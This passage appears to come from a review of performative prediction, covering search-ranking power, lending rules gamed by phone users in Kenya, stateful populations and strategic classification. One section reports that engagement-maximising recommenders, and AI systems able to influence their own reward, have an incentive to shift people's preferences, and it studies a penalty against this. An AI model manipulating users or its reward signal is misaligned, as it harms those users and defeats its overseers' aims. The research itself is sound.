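Hardt and colleagues also analyse a setting in which each person picks one of C firms at random and every firm minimises its loss over the whole population. As C grows, the firms' common model approaches a stable one. If the firms collude, they choose the optimal model, as a monopolist would. For the coin, the common model is θ = 0.2/(0.8 − 0.2/C), which gives 0.33 for one lender, 0.29 for two and 0.26 for ten. More competition brings the forecasts closer to the truth because each lender benefits less from exaggerating.

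Alternatives can also exist within a single platform, if it lets users choose between algorithms. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) studies this in an experiment that first measures subjects' preferences and then gives them choices with personalised recommendations. Subjects chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm served their interests alone. Letting users choose between algorithms would reduce a platform's power only if they could also recognise which algorithm serves them.

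### Measuring power in online search

In 2017, the European Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The amount of traffic such changes redirect reflects Google's performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated this amount in *An engine not a camera*, without access to Google's systems.

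They wrote a browser extension that rearranges search pages. When a participant searches, the extension hides the results, applies a randomly chosen arrangement and then shows the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. It either leaves the page unchanged or makes one of six changes. Three of these swap two of the top three results. The other three hide shopping boxes, hide shopping boxes and advertisements, or hide both and also swap the first two results. The extension records which position the participant clicks but not what they searched for. Repeating a search brings up the same arrangement, so participants don't see the results move.

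Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unreliable records and each person's first four days. On Google, these were the main effects:

| Change | Effect on the result that loses its place |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | Share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
| First result moved down two places | Share of clicks falls by 27 percentage points |
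| Second result moved down one place | Loses 39% of its clicks |
| First result moved down one place, with ads and boxes above | Loses 66% of its clicks |

Since performative power is the largest effect of any available action, the effect of a single action is a lower bound on it. The first two rows therefore give lower bounds of 0.19 and 0.27 on Google's power over clicks on the top result. Hardt and colleagues had earlier derived a bound from a study of search advertising, where the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second. That was a 21% increase over the second slot's click rate, but small in absolute terms because people rarely click on advertisements.

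The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they may not represent all searchers. The effect of moving a result down two places is better supported, because the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for the United Kingdom. The 66% figure is less certain because it is based on fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among seven arrangements. These were the 3.2% of clicks made on pages where Google would show a shopping box. The effect looked even larger on Microsoft's Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

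The experiment also assumes that rearranging one page of results doesn't change how people use later ones. This is plausible for occasional small swaps, but if Google always put the best result second, searchers might learn to look there. The bounds therefore describe what Google could do in the short run, while people still trust its ranking. The Commission had to stop its own Bing experiment after a week because users noticed the poorer results.

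Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that every ranking they tried was close to performatively stable, so if a search engine judged its ranking by clicks, almost any order would look correct. Google's order still seemed to reflect relevance, because the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there.

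To connect clicks to the antitrust case, they suppose that 80% of a rival's search traffic comes from Google, and that 70% of this comes when the rival is in the top two places. They also reduce the 66% effect by a factor of 0.8. They then estimate that Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the rival's search traffic. The first two figures are assumptions, but an investigator could replace them with figures from traffic records.

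Later experiments measured effects on opinions as well as clicks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a similar browser extension on the social network X to show participants more or fewer posts expressing partisan animosity. This changed how participants felt about political opponents. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects, so a result for one platform may not hold for another.

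### Penalising changes in preferences

These experiments measure an effect by producing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead proposed that designers estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before deploying it. They were concerned about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, which have an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. An AI system that can influence the reward function it is trained on has a similar incentive.

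Their method has four steps.

1. Train a neural network on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and an assumed formula turns these into probabilities of choosing each item. Training makes the actual choices as probable as possible.
2. Simulate a new recommender. Draw a user's preferences from the network's estimate, let the recommender offer a list of items, draw a choice, add it to the history and repeat.
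3. Choose baselines, meaning courses of preference that the designer considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the change under the random recommender the "natural" shift.
4. Score each chosen item by the user's current preferences and also by the baseline preferences. Train the recommender on a weighted sum of these scores.

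Engagement is the inner product uᵀx, where u lists a user's preferences and x lists an item's features. Suppose a viewer starts with a preference of 1 for cooking and 0 for politics, and a recommender reverses the two. A politics video now scores 1 by the viewer's current preferences but 0 by the initial ones. Judged by engagement alone, this change would look like a success.

They tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users tended to choose items they liked, and gradually adopted preferences that the items they expected to see would satisfy. At 80° and 270°, the researchers made users' choices more predictable than at nearby directions, so that a recommender could gain by moving people there. Four recommenders trained directly on these users received the following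 scores, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. What they chose there had no value according to their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting drop in engagement slight, but it was 30%.

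A real designer would have to use the learned model of users instead of the users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues trained both long-term recommenders this way, the penalised one still scored higher under the model, at 15.2 against 7.2. The true scores were 15.5 and 3.4, so the estimate for the unpenalised, more manipulative recommender was about twice its true score. A designer who used such estimates to decide whether a recommender was safe enough, rather than just to compare two, could approve a harmful one.

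The simulation shows that the penalty can work in an environment built to give a recommender both the means and the incentive to manipulate its users. It can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, which Carroll and colleagues said nobody had measured. The later experiments on X give some evidence about real people, but they measured the effects of changing live feeds, so they don't test whether a designer could have predicted the shift.

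### The choice of a baseline

Penalising departures from initial preferences discourages manipulation, but it also discourages a recommender from introducing people to new interests, such as jazz. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. The random recommender allows preferences to change, but it isn't neutral, because what it shows depends on the catalogue. If most videos are about football, people will mostly see football. In the simulation, the "natural" shift moved preferences in the opposite direction from the shift that the unpenalised recommenders caused. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to know how preferences would develop if people could consider everything available, but no one can collect such data.

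Choosing the weights is also a value judgement. The scores in the table count all three sets of preferences equally. If each baseline counted less than about 0.18 times as much as current preferences, the long-term recommender without a penalty would score higher than the penalised one.

Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't avoid this judgement by leaving out the penalty, because that treats every change in preferences as harmless. They combine several baselines to reduce the influence of any one, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. This is a good defence of using baselines as a warning but a weaker one of training on them, because the recommender then acts on the designer's choice of baselines without anyone investigating.

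Experiments also need a baseline. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, which has effects of its own because it gives more space to accounts that post often.

### Wanted influence and harmful influence

Some predictions are made in order to change what happens, as with the school districts' estimates of graduation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge, so that staff can give them extra care. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which can cause the death.

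Performative risk can be lower for a model that leads a hospital to harm patients than for one that leads it to help them. Suppose one model predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital and another predicts the risk of death. Each predicts 80%, which would be accurate if nobody acted on it, for an expected squared error of 0.16. If the hospital responds to the first prediction with extra care that cuts the risk of return to 30%, the error rises to 0.46. If it responds to the second by withdrawing treatment, which raises the risk of death to 95%, the error falls to 0.07.

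Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Khosrowi rejects both simple responses to the influence of predictions. Welcoming it may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility, and counteracting it may give up real benefits. A hospital could avoid both problems by using the model to estimate the risk a patient would face without extra care, and separately judging the care by whether fewer patients return. A limit on steering would then forbid changing people to improve a model's score, but allow changing them for a purpose that someone has stated and can defend.

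Performative power doesn't capture this distinction, since both hospital models may have a lot of it. Hardt and colleagues accept that power is not the same as harm, and describe power as a "potential for harm" that shows a regulator where to look. To assess harm with this measure, they say, an investigator must choose data that matter to people, measure distance by the loss people suffer, and consider actions the firm actually takes. The search experiment does part of this for the demoted website, which loses visitors. It doesn't show that searchers were worse off, because the links they clicked instead may have served them equally well.

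Low power doesn't rule out harm either, because the measure is an average. A change that takes 100 hours from 1% of viewers counts the same as one that takes a single hour from every viewer. An average can also hide differences between groups. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* notes that liberal users moved only slightly, while conservatives and independents moved further to the right. An investigator who cares about the worst-affected people would need to report effects for each group separately.

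### What the other three views can accept

Someone who favours retraining can agree that a firm shouldn't set out to steer people, since retraining only fits a model to current data. But stable models steer people too, as the coin example and the search rankings show, so they would have to accept some check besides stability. Retraining can already include one such check, Hardt's penalty on large predictions, which keeps a video site's feedback from building up.

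Designers who try to anticipate how people will respond to a model can also limit steering when optimising it, either by ruling out some models or by penalising the changes a model causes. Carroll and colleagues use a penalty. Limiting steering before deployment relies on the same uncertain estimates of people's responses as anticipating them does.

The causal view is needed to show that a firm steered anyone, because that requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. This view would also exempt changes that improve the outcome, such as the money-management course. That exemption is easy to grant when borrowers and lender both want the loan repaid. It is harder to apply to a video site, because a causal model can show that recommendations changed what a viewer enjoys without showing whether the viewer is better off.

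## Do people respond as the formulas assume?

Most of the models so far assume that applicants know the lender's rule and respond to it optimally, and that the lender knows what each change costs them. Podimata notes that people who adapt to real decision rules rarely know them fully. The full-knowledge assumption came from Stackelberg games. Researchers have since proposed several models of people with partial information, but none has become standard.

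Retraining depends least on these assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in the simplest case, it requires only samples of the data that each model produces. People don't have to understand the model, as long as their behaviour changes only a little when the model does. Methods for finding the optimal model often also require a mathematical description of how people respond. In the lending example, a cutoff of 650 was optimal only because every applicant knew the cutoff, responded to it exactly and could raise their score by up to 50 points.

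A causal model that uses only causes of the outcome stays accurate however people respond. But it encourages improvement only if people know what it rewards and find the effort worthwhile. Someone who wants to limit how much a model steers people does not need to assume that people are rational, but does need a reliable measurement or forecast of that effect.

### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

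In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested the assumptions on people in Nairobi. Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones, and about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Some people game these scores. One man studied a lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

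Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to their phone use instead. They recruited 1,557 adults, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their calls, texts and other activity. Each week the app offered a payment in one of three forms.

1. In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use. These weeks showed how people normally behave.
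2. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated what it costs people to change each behaviour.
3. In the final weeks, the payment depended on what a model inferred about the person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner.

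In the final stage, the researchers randomly gave people one of two kinds of rule. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, fitted to normal behaviour. The other rule, which they call strategy-robust, anticipates the response. It chooses a constant α and weights β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the payment the researchers wanted to make, x is the person's normal phone use and C contains the costs of changing each behaviour. The term x + C⁻¹β is the best response from the credit simulation, except that costs now differ between behaviours and between people. The researchers also varied what people knew. Some participants learned only which trait the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and a calculator for working out their pay.

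### What people changed

People did more of what the app paid for, and some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The fitted costs imply that paying one cent per text sent adds about 29 texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call adds about two calls. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than features such as the variation in someone's talk time. The combined evidence that people responded is strong, but many of the individual estimates are imprecise.

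In an appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) plotted changes in behaviour against the size of the payment and found a roughly straight line, which fits the formula's assumption that costs grow with the square of the change. People seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, though few participants faced deductions. They also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

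The assumption that people know the rule mattered most. The standard income rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Participants who saw only the target had to guess how a high earner uses a phone, and apparently guessed badly. On average they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were within the range of chance. Those who saw the formula made more calls and sent fewer texts, again with wide margins of error. Across all the final-stage rules, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't.

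The table gives the typical error in payments, in dollars, across all the traits.

| Rule | Formula hidden, measured | Formula shown, predicted | Formula shown, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 7.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.02 | 4.13 |

With the formula shown, anticipating people's responses reduced the error by 11%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). With the formula hidden, the reduction was 2% and could easily be chance. For income alone, there were too few weekly observations of people who saw the formula (164) to establish a difference between the rules. Showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule when disclosing it would limit the increase to 9%.

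The predictions were much less accurate for the standard rule than for the robust one. The model of behaviour predicted that people's responses would raise the standard rule's error from $3.66 on normal behaviour to $7.78, but the measured increase from showing the formula was only $0.86. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need exact costs. This makes the approach more useful for choosing between rules than for forecasting how much harm a particular rule would do.

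The experiment also had limits that matter for lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and each rule could use at most three features, so that people could read it on a small screen. The average payment was about $4 a week, and someone might try harder for a large loan. The analysis left out weeks in which people didn't accept the offer or upload their data. The traits were fixed, so every change in behaviour was gaming, and the experiment couldn't show whether people would improve themselves to satisfy a model. Payments rose gradually with behaviour, so nobody faced a cutoff like those used in many lending and school decisions.

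### Simulations based on the Kenyan data

The researchers compared retraining with the robust method by simulation, using the costs they had measured, rather than by retraining a model on participants' responses week after week. For income and intelligence, the retrained rule performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than before any retraining. These results are evidence about a fitted formula, which predicted far more damage to the standard rule than real people caused.

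Results for fully artificial populations depend heavily on the set-up. In one example in the 2025 paper, retraining on the latest data alternates between bad rules and never settles. In an example from an earlier version of the work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the developer trains on all the data collected so far. The loss falls from 3,961 to 4.4 in three refits, but takes about a thousand refits to get close to the robust rule's 1.94. A developer might reasonably accept the third refit if people tolerated the mistakes made by the earlier rules.

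The researchers also asked whether a designer could guess the costs instead of measuring them. They had 171 people, 13 of them experts, predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation, a rule built on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

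### Misjudging the model and planning ahead

People may misunderstand a formula even when they can see it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) combines user studies with a model of people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives each feature. It shows that these mistakes can help or harm the institution using the classifier.

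The earlier example with savings and phone bills shows why. When borrowers know that the phone-bill record has a weight of ½, their gaming adds ε²/16 to the lender's squared error. If they think the weight is 1, they game the record twice as much, and the added error is four times as large. The borrowers are also worse off, because the extra effort uses up everything they gain from the higher score. If they think the weight is 0, they don't game the record, and the lender is as accurate as it was on the original data.

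People also respond to rules that nobody has explained to them, and they can guess correctly which answers might help them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

On platforms that learn from their users, people may also think about what the model will learn next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, 2024) studied this in a lab experiment with a custom-built music player, varying what participants knew about the recommendation algorithm and how their actions would affect later outcomes. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in ordinary life. Some said they ignore content they like so that a platform won't show them too much of it. Cen concludes that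 such behaviour is common. The survey answers show that many people think this way, but they don't measure how far people's clicks depart from their tastes.

Strategic clicking doesn't fit the best-response formula, in which people react to the model now in use. A listener who skips a song she likes is reacting to how the platform will update its model. If the platform announced that it had stopped learning from clicks, she would have no reason to skip the song, even though the deployed model hadn't changed. The platform's distribution map would therefore have to depend on the training procedure as well as on θ. Retraining on her clicks would also make the model underestimate how much she likes the song.

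### Responses with errors

If everyone in the lending example responded exactly to a cutoff of 650, applicants would bunch at that score and nobody would present a score between 600 and 649. An applicant with a true score of 600 would add 50 points, but would add none if the cutoff rose to 651. If many applicants had a true score of 600, a one-point change in the cutoff would change all their responses at once.

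*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that real data often don't show such abrupt changes, and proves that there may be no stable model if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. Suppose that one applicant in ten, at every score, ignores the rule. With any cutoff between 600 and 650, the only people who present scores of at least 600 but below the cutoff are qualified applicants who ignored the rule. On these data, the lender would do better to lower the cutoff to 600 and accept them. Once it does, 450 unqualified applicants raise their scores to exactly 600, and a higher cutoff would do better on the new data. If the lender raises the cutoff one point at a time, it reaches 624 before 600 would again do better on the data, and the cycle restarts. Without the people who ignore the rule, every cutoff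 from 625 to 650 was stable.

The proposed remedy is a **noisy response**, in which each person reacts to a slightly wrong version of the rule. This makes the combined response smoother and may change which model is optimal. To see the effect on the best cutoff, we can divide the applicants into five equal groups whose estimates of the cutoff are 20 points too low, 10 too low, correct, 10 too high and 20 too high.

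- People who place it too low stop short, so they get in only if their true score already reaches the cutoff.
- People who place it correctly get in from up to 50 points below.
- People who place it too high overshoot and get in, but the extra points cost them effort, so they give up sooner. They get in from up to 40 or 30 points below.

The lender now makes the fewest errors with a cutoff of 630, which misclassifies 180 people. A cutoff of 650 would reject 260 qualified applicants. The lower cutoff also reduces the social burden from 0.25 to 0.09. The presented scores form five smaller clusters instead of one, and they would spread into a hump if beliefs differed more finely.

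The Kenyan data support including this kind of variation, although the researchers modelled differences in how easily people can change their behaviour, not mistakes about the rule. Their model ranked the disclosed rules well by accuracy when it included the part of these differences that they couldn't explain. Without that part, it did no better than assuming that nobody responds. This fits the phone-bill example, where the lender couldn't correct for uneven gaming. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the amount of variation partly by judgement and checked it against results as the experiment went on.

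### Telling the model's effect from other changes

A lender whose data have changed may not know whether borrowers are responding to its model's scores or have lost their jobs in a recession. Ordinary methods for detecting drift (a change in the distribution of data over time) can't tell these causes apart. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses the predictions as an experiment.

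1. Divide the range of a feature into bands and give every record in a band the same prediction, 1 or 0, in alternating bands like the squares of a checkerboard. The prediction doesn't depend on what is likely to be true.
2. After a fixed number of records, called a trial, swap the predictions between bands, and keep swapping after every trial.
3. For each trial, compare the first and last records to see whether each kind of case has become more or less common.
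4. Test whether these changes differ between cases that received the correct prediction and cases that received the wrong one. If they do, the predictions are probably influencing the data.

A recession that affects both sets of cases alike shouldn't produce such a difference, because each band receives both predictions in turn.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 records, in which a correct prediction made similar records more common later. The method detected more of the effects in longer trials, because the feedback had more time to build up. When the predictions had no influence, it still reported an effect in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The researchers consider this promising, but they set the threshold to allow chance findings about 1% of the time for each class, so 20% is high for a lender that wants to attribute a change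 to its model. They also found that other kinds of drift can hide the model's effect.

The test would do harm in practice, because a lender would have to approve and reject applicants by a pattern that ignores their risk. Letting an ordinary classifier handle some of the cases reduces this harm but makes the effect harder to detect. The test can also miss an immediate response, because it measures change between the start and end of a trial. In the biased coin example, each prediction affects its own outcome at once, so the effect doesn't grow during the trial.

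The Kenyan researchers made a more direct comparison, between people who faced different rules in the same week. If a holiday made everyone call more, the difference between the groups would still show the effect of the rule. The search experiment described earlier works in a similar way. Both designs assume that a rule given to one person doesn't affect the others. This may be false even for phone use, since someone paid to make calls also increases the number of calls other people receive.

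### An experiment that could decide between the views

The Kenyan results favour anticipation when people can see the rule and the designer has tested how they respond. They give little reason to prefer it when the rule is secret. Retraining doesn't depend on any theory of how people think, but the evidence that it works in this setting comes from simulations. The causal approach is untested here because the traits were fixed. But the results suggest a hidden rule would be a poor way to encourage improvement, since people told only the target often changed the wrong things. For limits on steering, the gap between $7.78 and $4.64 is a reason to measure a model's effect on a small group before relying on a forecast.

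A further experiment could compare the four views directly, using an outcome that people can change, such as their score on a bookkeeping test. The researchers would pay participants according to a model's prediction of that score. The model would use hours spent in an online course, which may teach participants something, and how often they open the app, which teaches them nothing. The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups and run the experiment for perhaps ten rounds. The first group's model would be retrained after each round. The second group's model would be trained to account for how people respond to it. The third group's model would reward only the features that an earlier trial had shown to raise test scores. The fourth group would have the same type of model as the second, but with a limit on how far it could change people's use of their time. The fifth group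 would receive a fixed payment, to show what people do without a model.

Half of each group would see the formula. Within each half, some people would receive payments that rise gradually and others a single payment for passing a cutoff, which would show whether scores bunch at the cutoff. The researchers would record prediction error, test scores and the time people spent, because proponents of the four views disagree about which of these matters. If the retrained model became as accurate as the anticipating one within a few rounds, there would be little reason to estimate first how hard it is for people to change their behavior. If the anticipating model predicted well but people spent hours opening the app, it would have wasted their time. The causal model's lower accuracy would be justified only if its group learned more bookkeeping than the others.

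## Does the response depend only on the current model?

In the experiment just proposed, a participant who learned bookkeeping in the first five rounds would still know it in the sixth, whatever the model then rewarded. The basic framework doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data.

The assumption that the response depends only on the current model can fail in real populations. A borrower who set up automatic payments to score better under an old model will probably keep them. Some applicants learn of a changed rule later than others. People who frequently deal with a platform may act with its next model in mind. Long use of a service, including a language model, may change what people like. One person's response can also depend on what everyone else does.

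### A population with a memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. If the population's data now have distribution d and the lender deploys θ, the next distribution is

d′ = Tr(d; θ).

The basic framework is the special case in which Tr ignores d. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies another special case, in which the population consists of fixed groups whose proportions change with the model's accuracy on each group.

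Brown and colleagues limit the response with a single constant κ. (They call it ε, which here already stands for sensitivity to the model alone.) For any two distributions and any two models,

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ κ W(d, d′) + κ‖θ − θ′‖.

If κ is below 1 and a lender keeps using one model, the population will settle on the same distribution wherever it started. If κ is 1 or more, the population may never settle, and could alternate between two distributions even though the model does not change.

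Retraining now has to reach a **stable pair**, a model and a distribution that fit each other: the model is the best fit to the distribution, and deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining in every round converges to the only such pair if

κ(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where β and γ are again the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. The original convergence theorem required only εβ/γ < 1. The new condition is stricter because a population with a memory can accumulate small responses. Two models at distance 1 move the data at most κ apart in the first round, κ + κ² after two rounds, and κ/(1 − κ) in the long run. Putting this long-run figure in place of ε in the old condition gives the new one.

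Their counterexample uses squared error and an outcome that follows y′ = 1 + κy + κθ, where κy is the memory term. With κ = 0.6, retraining would converge to 2.5 without the memory term, but with it retraining produces 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and the values keep growing.

The optimal model also needs a new definition, because a model's loss depends on what the lender deployed before. Brown and colleagues judge each model by its loss after the population has settled. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this standard compares single models that stay in use and does not cover plans that switch between models.

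### A coin that responds slowly

We can extend the biased coin example to show how memory affects each approach. Brown and colleagues study this kind of response, but the figures here are not theirs. Suppose the repayment rate moves only halfway each round from its current value to the one the deployed model would eventually produce. In the long run nothing changes, so the stable model is still θ = 0.25 and the optimal one is still 0.33.

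Retraining still converges to its target, 0.25. Starting from the historical data, the successive models are 0.20, 0.22, 0.232, 0.239 and so on. Each refit removes 40% of the remaining distance, compared with 80% for the original coin. The theorem just fails to cover this case, because κ has to be at least 0.5 to allow for the memory, which makes κ(1 + β/γ) equal to 1. The theorem uses this one constant for both effects, so it allows for a response to the model as strong as the memory, although the actual response is only 0.1 per round.

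A slow response can even help the forecaster. In the polling example, where voters react against the forecast, suppose that 30% support the candidate at first and that a forecast of 30% moves support only halfway towards 70%. Support is then 50%, and a forecaster who next publishes 50% will be right.

Anticipation does worse, because it relies on an estimate of the response. A lender that deploys θ = 0.20 for one round sees repayment in the +1 group rise from 70% to 72%, and puts ε at 0.1 instead of 0.2. It then calculates the optimum as 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.25. Keeping the test model in use for longer brings the estimate closer to the truth:

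| Rounds the test model stays in use | Estimated ε | Model chosen | Long-run performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.1847 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.1834 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.1833 |

The one-round test leads to the stable model only because repayment happens to close half the gap each round. If it closed only a quarter, the lender would choose 0.22, with a risk of 0.1907, and would have done better by retraining. Plug-in methods have the same weakness, since more records from the first round only make the wrong estimate more precise. Izzo and colleagues' method for gradual responses avoids the problem, and it substantially outperformed earlier methods in their experiments.

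A lender can detect this kind of memory by comparing successive changes in θ as it retrains. In the original coin, each change is 0.2 times the one before. In the slow coin, the first ratio is 0.1 and the second is 0.6. A lender that used only the first ratio would expect θ to settle at 0.22, but would see the mistake after training a fourth model.

### How long to wait

A lender might prefer to let people settle before each refit. Brown and colleagues used the credit data to compare refitting every round with refitting every third round. One group of people responded to the current model, another to the previous one, and a third to the one before that. Refitting every third round generally needed fewer refits but more rounds in total. It only slightly reduced the slower groups' disadvantage. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the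 slowest when the lender refitted every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. For delays of this kind, retraining converges under the original limit on ε.

Li and Wai (2022) prove in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* that small gradient steps, each using a few records, still approach the stable model when each new sample depends on the last. The expected squared distance to that model shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

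If the learner may randomise, stability requires even weaker assumptions about how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers learning algorithms whose average loss approaches that of the best single model on the same records. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has deployed is stable, however people respond. Retraining on all records so far is one such algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. In the earlier example where the outcome jumps at ½, this retraining approaches ½ instead of alternating between 0 and 1. They also extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. The extended result guarantees only that no single model would have fitted those data better, and a different history might have led to a lower loss.

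Waiting has a drawback when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share α of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect. A larger α makes it easier for retraining to converge, since only the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. But the outside source can change, which moves the stable model. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining's total excess loss, compared with always using the current stable model, grows at most in proportion to the total distance that model moves. Their guarantee for finding the moving optimum is much weaker, because it also multiplies the movement by the number of parameters and the square root of the number of rounds.

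Their model has no memory, and adding memory would make the lag worse. If the coin's stable model moved by 0.01 each round, retraining would trail it by about 0.0125 in the original version and 0.025 in the slow one. A long test also gives outside changes more time to distort the estimate of the response. If an improving economy raised repayment by one percentage point during the test with θ = 0.20, the lender would overestimate ε by 0.05.

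Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional claims that retraining is sensible if people don't respond too strongly to the model or to its history.

### Who moves first

Models of strategic classification usually assume that a decision-maker, such as a lender, publishes a rule and applicants then react. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who adjusts faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead and have to consider how the filter will respond to their new emails. Some ride-hailing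 drivers have led in this way by logging off together so that the pricing algorithm detected a shortage, then returning once fares had risen.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a learner can choose whether to lead or follow by changing how fast it updates its model. If its performative risk is convex, a learner that updates much more slowly than people adapt and tests small variations of its model approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads. If the learner updates much faster than people adapt, people who learn from experience approach the equilibrium in which they lead.

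The learner may prefer to follow. In a one-feature version of their linear regression example, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a person's original feature, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. People can add up to 3 units without changing the outcome. The model multiplies the feature by a weight and has no constant term. Leaving out noise, their formulas give:

| Who leads | Units people add | Weight | Learner's loss | Points people gain |
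|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When people lead, they hold back, because adding more would make the learner cut the weight. The learner can't get the same result by publishing a weight of 0.5 and keeping it, since everyone would then add 3 units and its loss would rise to 1.25. (A constant term would remove most of the problem here, because the learner could subtract a shift that is the same for everyone.)

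Zrnic and colleagues also study a logistic regression problem in which only people with the unfavourable label can change their features. They prove that neither the learner nor these people do worse when the people lead than when the learner leads. In simulations, both did better with the people leading if these people could shift their feature by up to 2 units and at most half of the population had the favourable label. The order made no difference when the limit was 1 unit or when 90% had the favourable label.

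These results assume the whole population acts as one player. In the table's second row, a single applicant among thousands could add 3 units instead of 1 and gain 1.5 points instead of 0.5, without noticeably affecting the weight. If everyone did this, the learner would cut the weight to 0.1 and they would all return to the outcome in the first row. The reversal therefore applies better to drivers who coordinate, or to a spammer who sends much of the spam, than to loan applicants who act separately.

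### People who plan ahead

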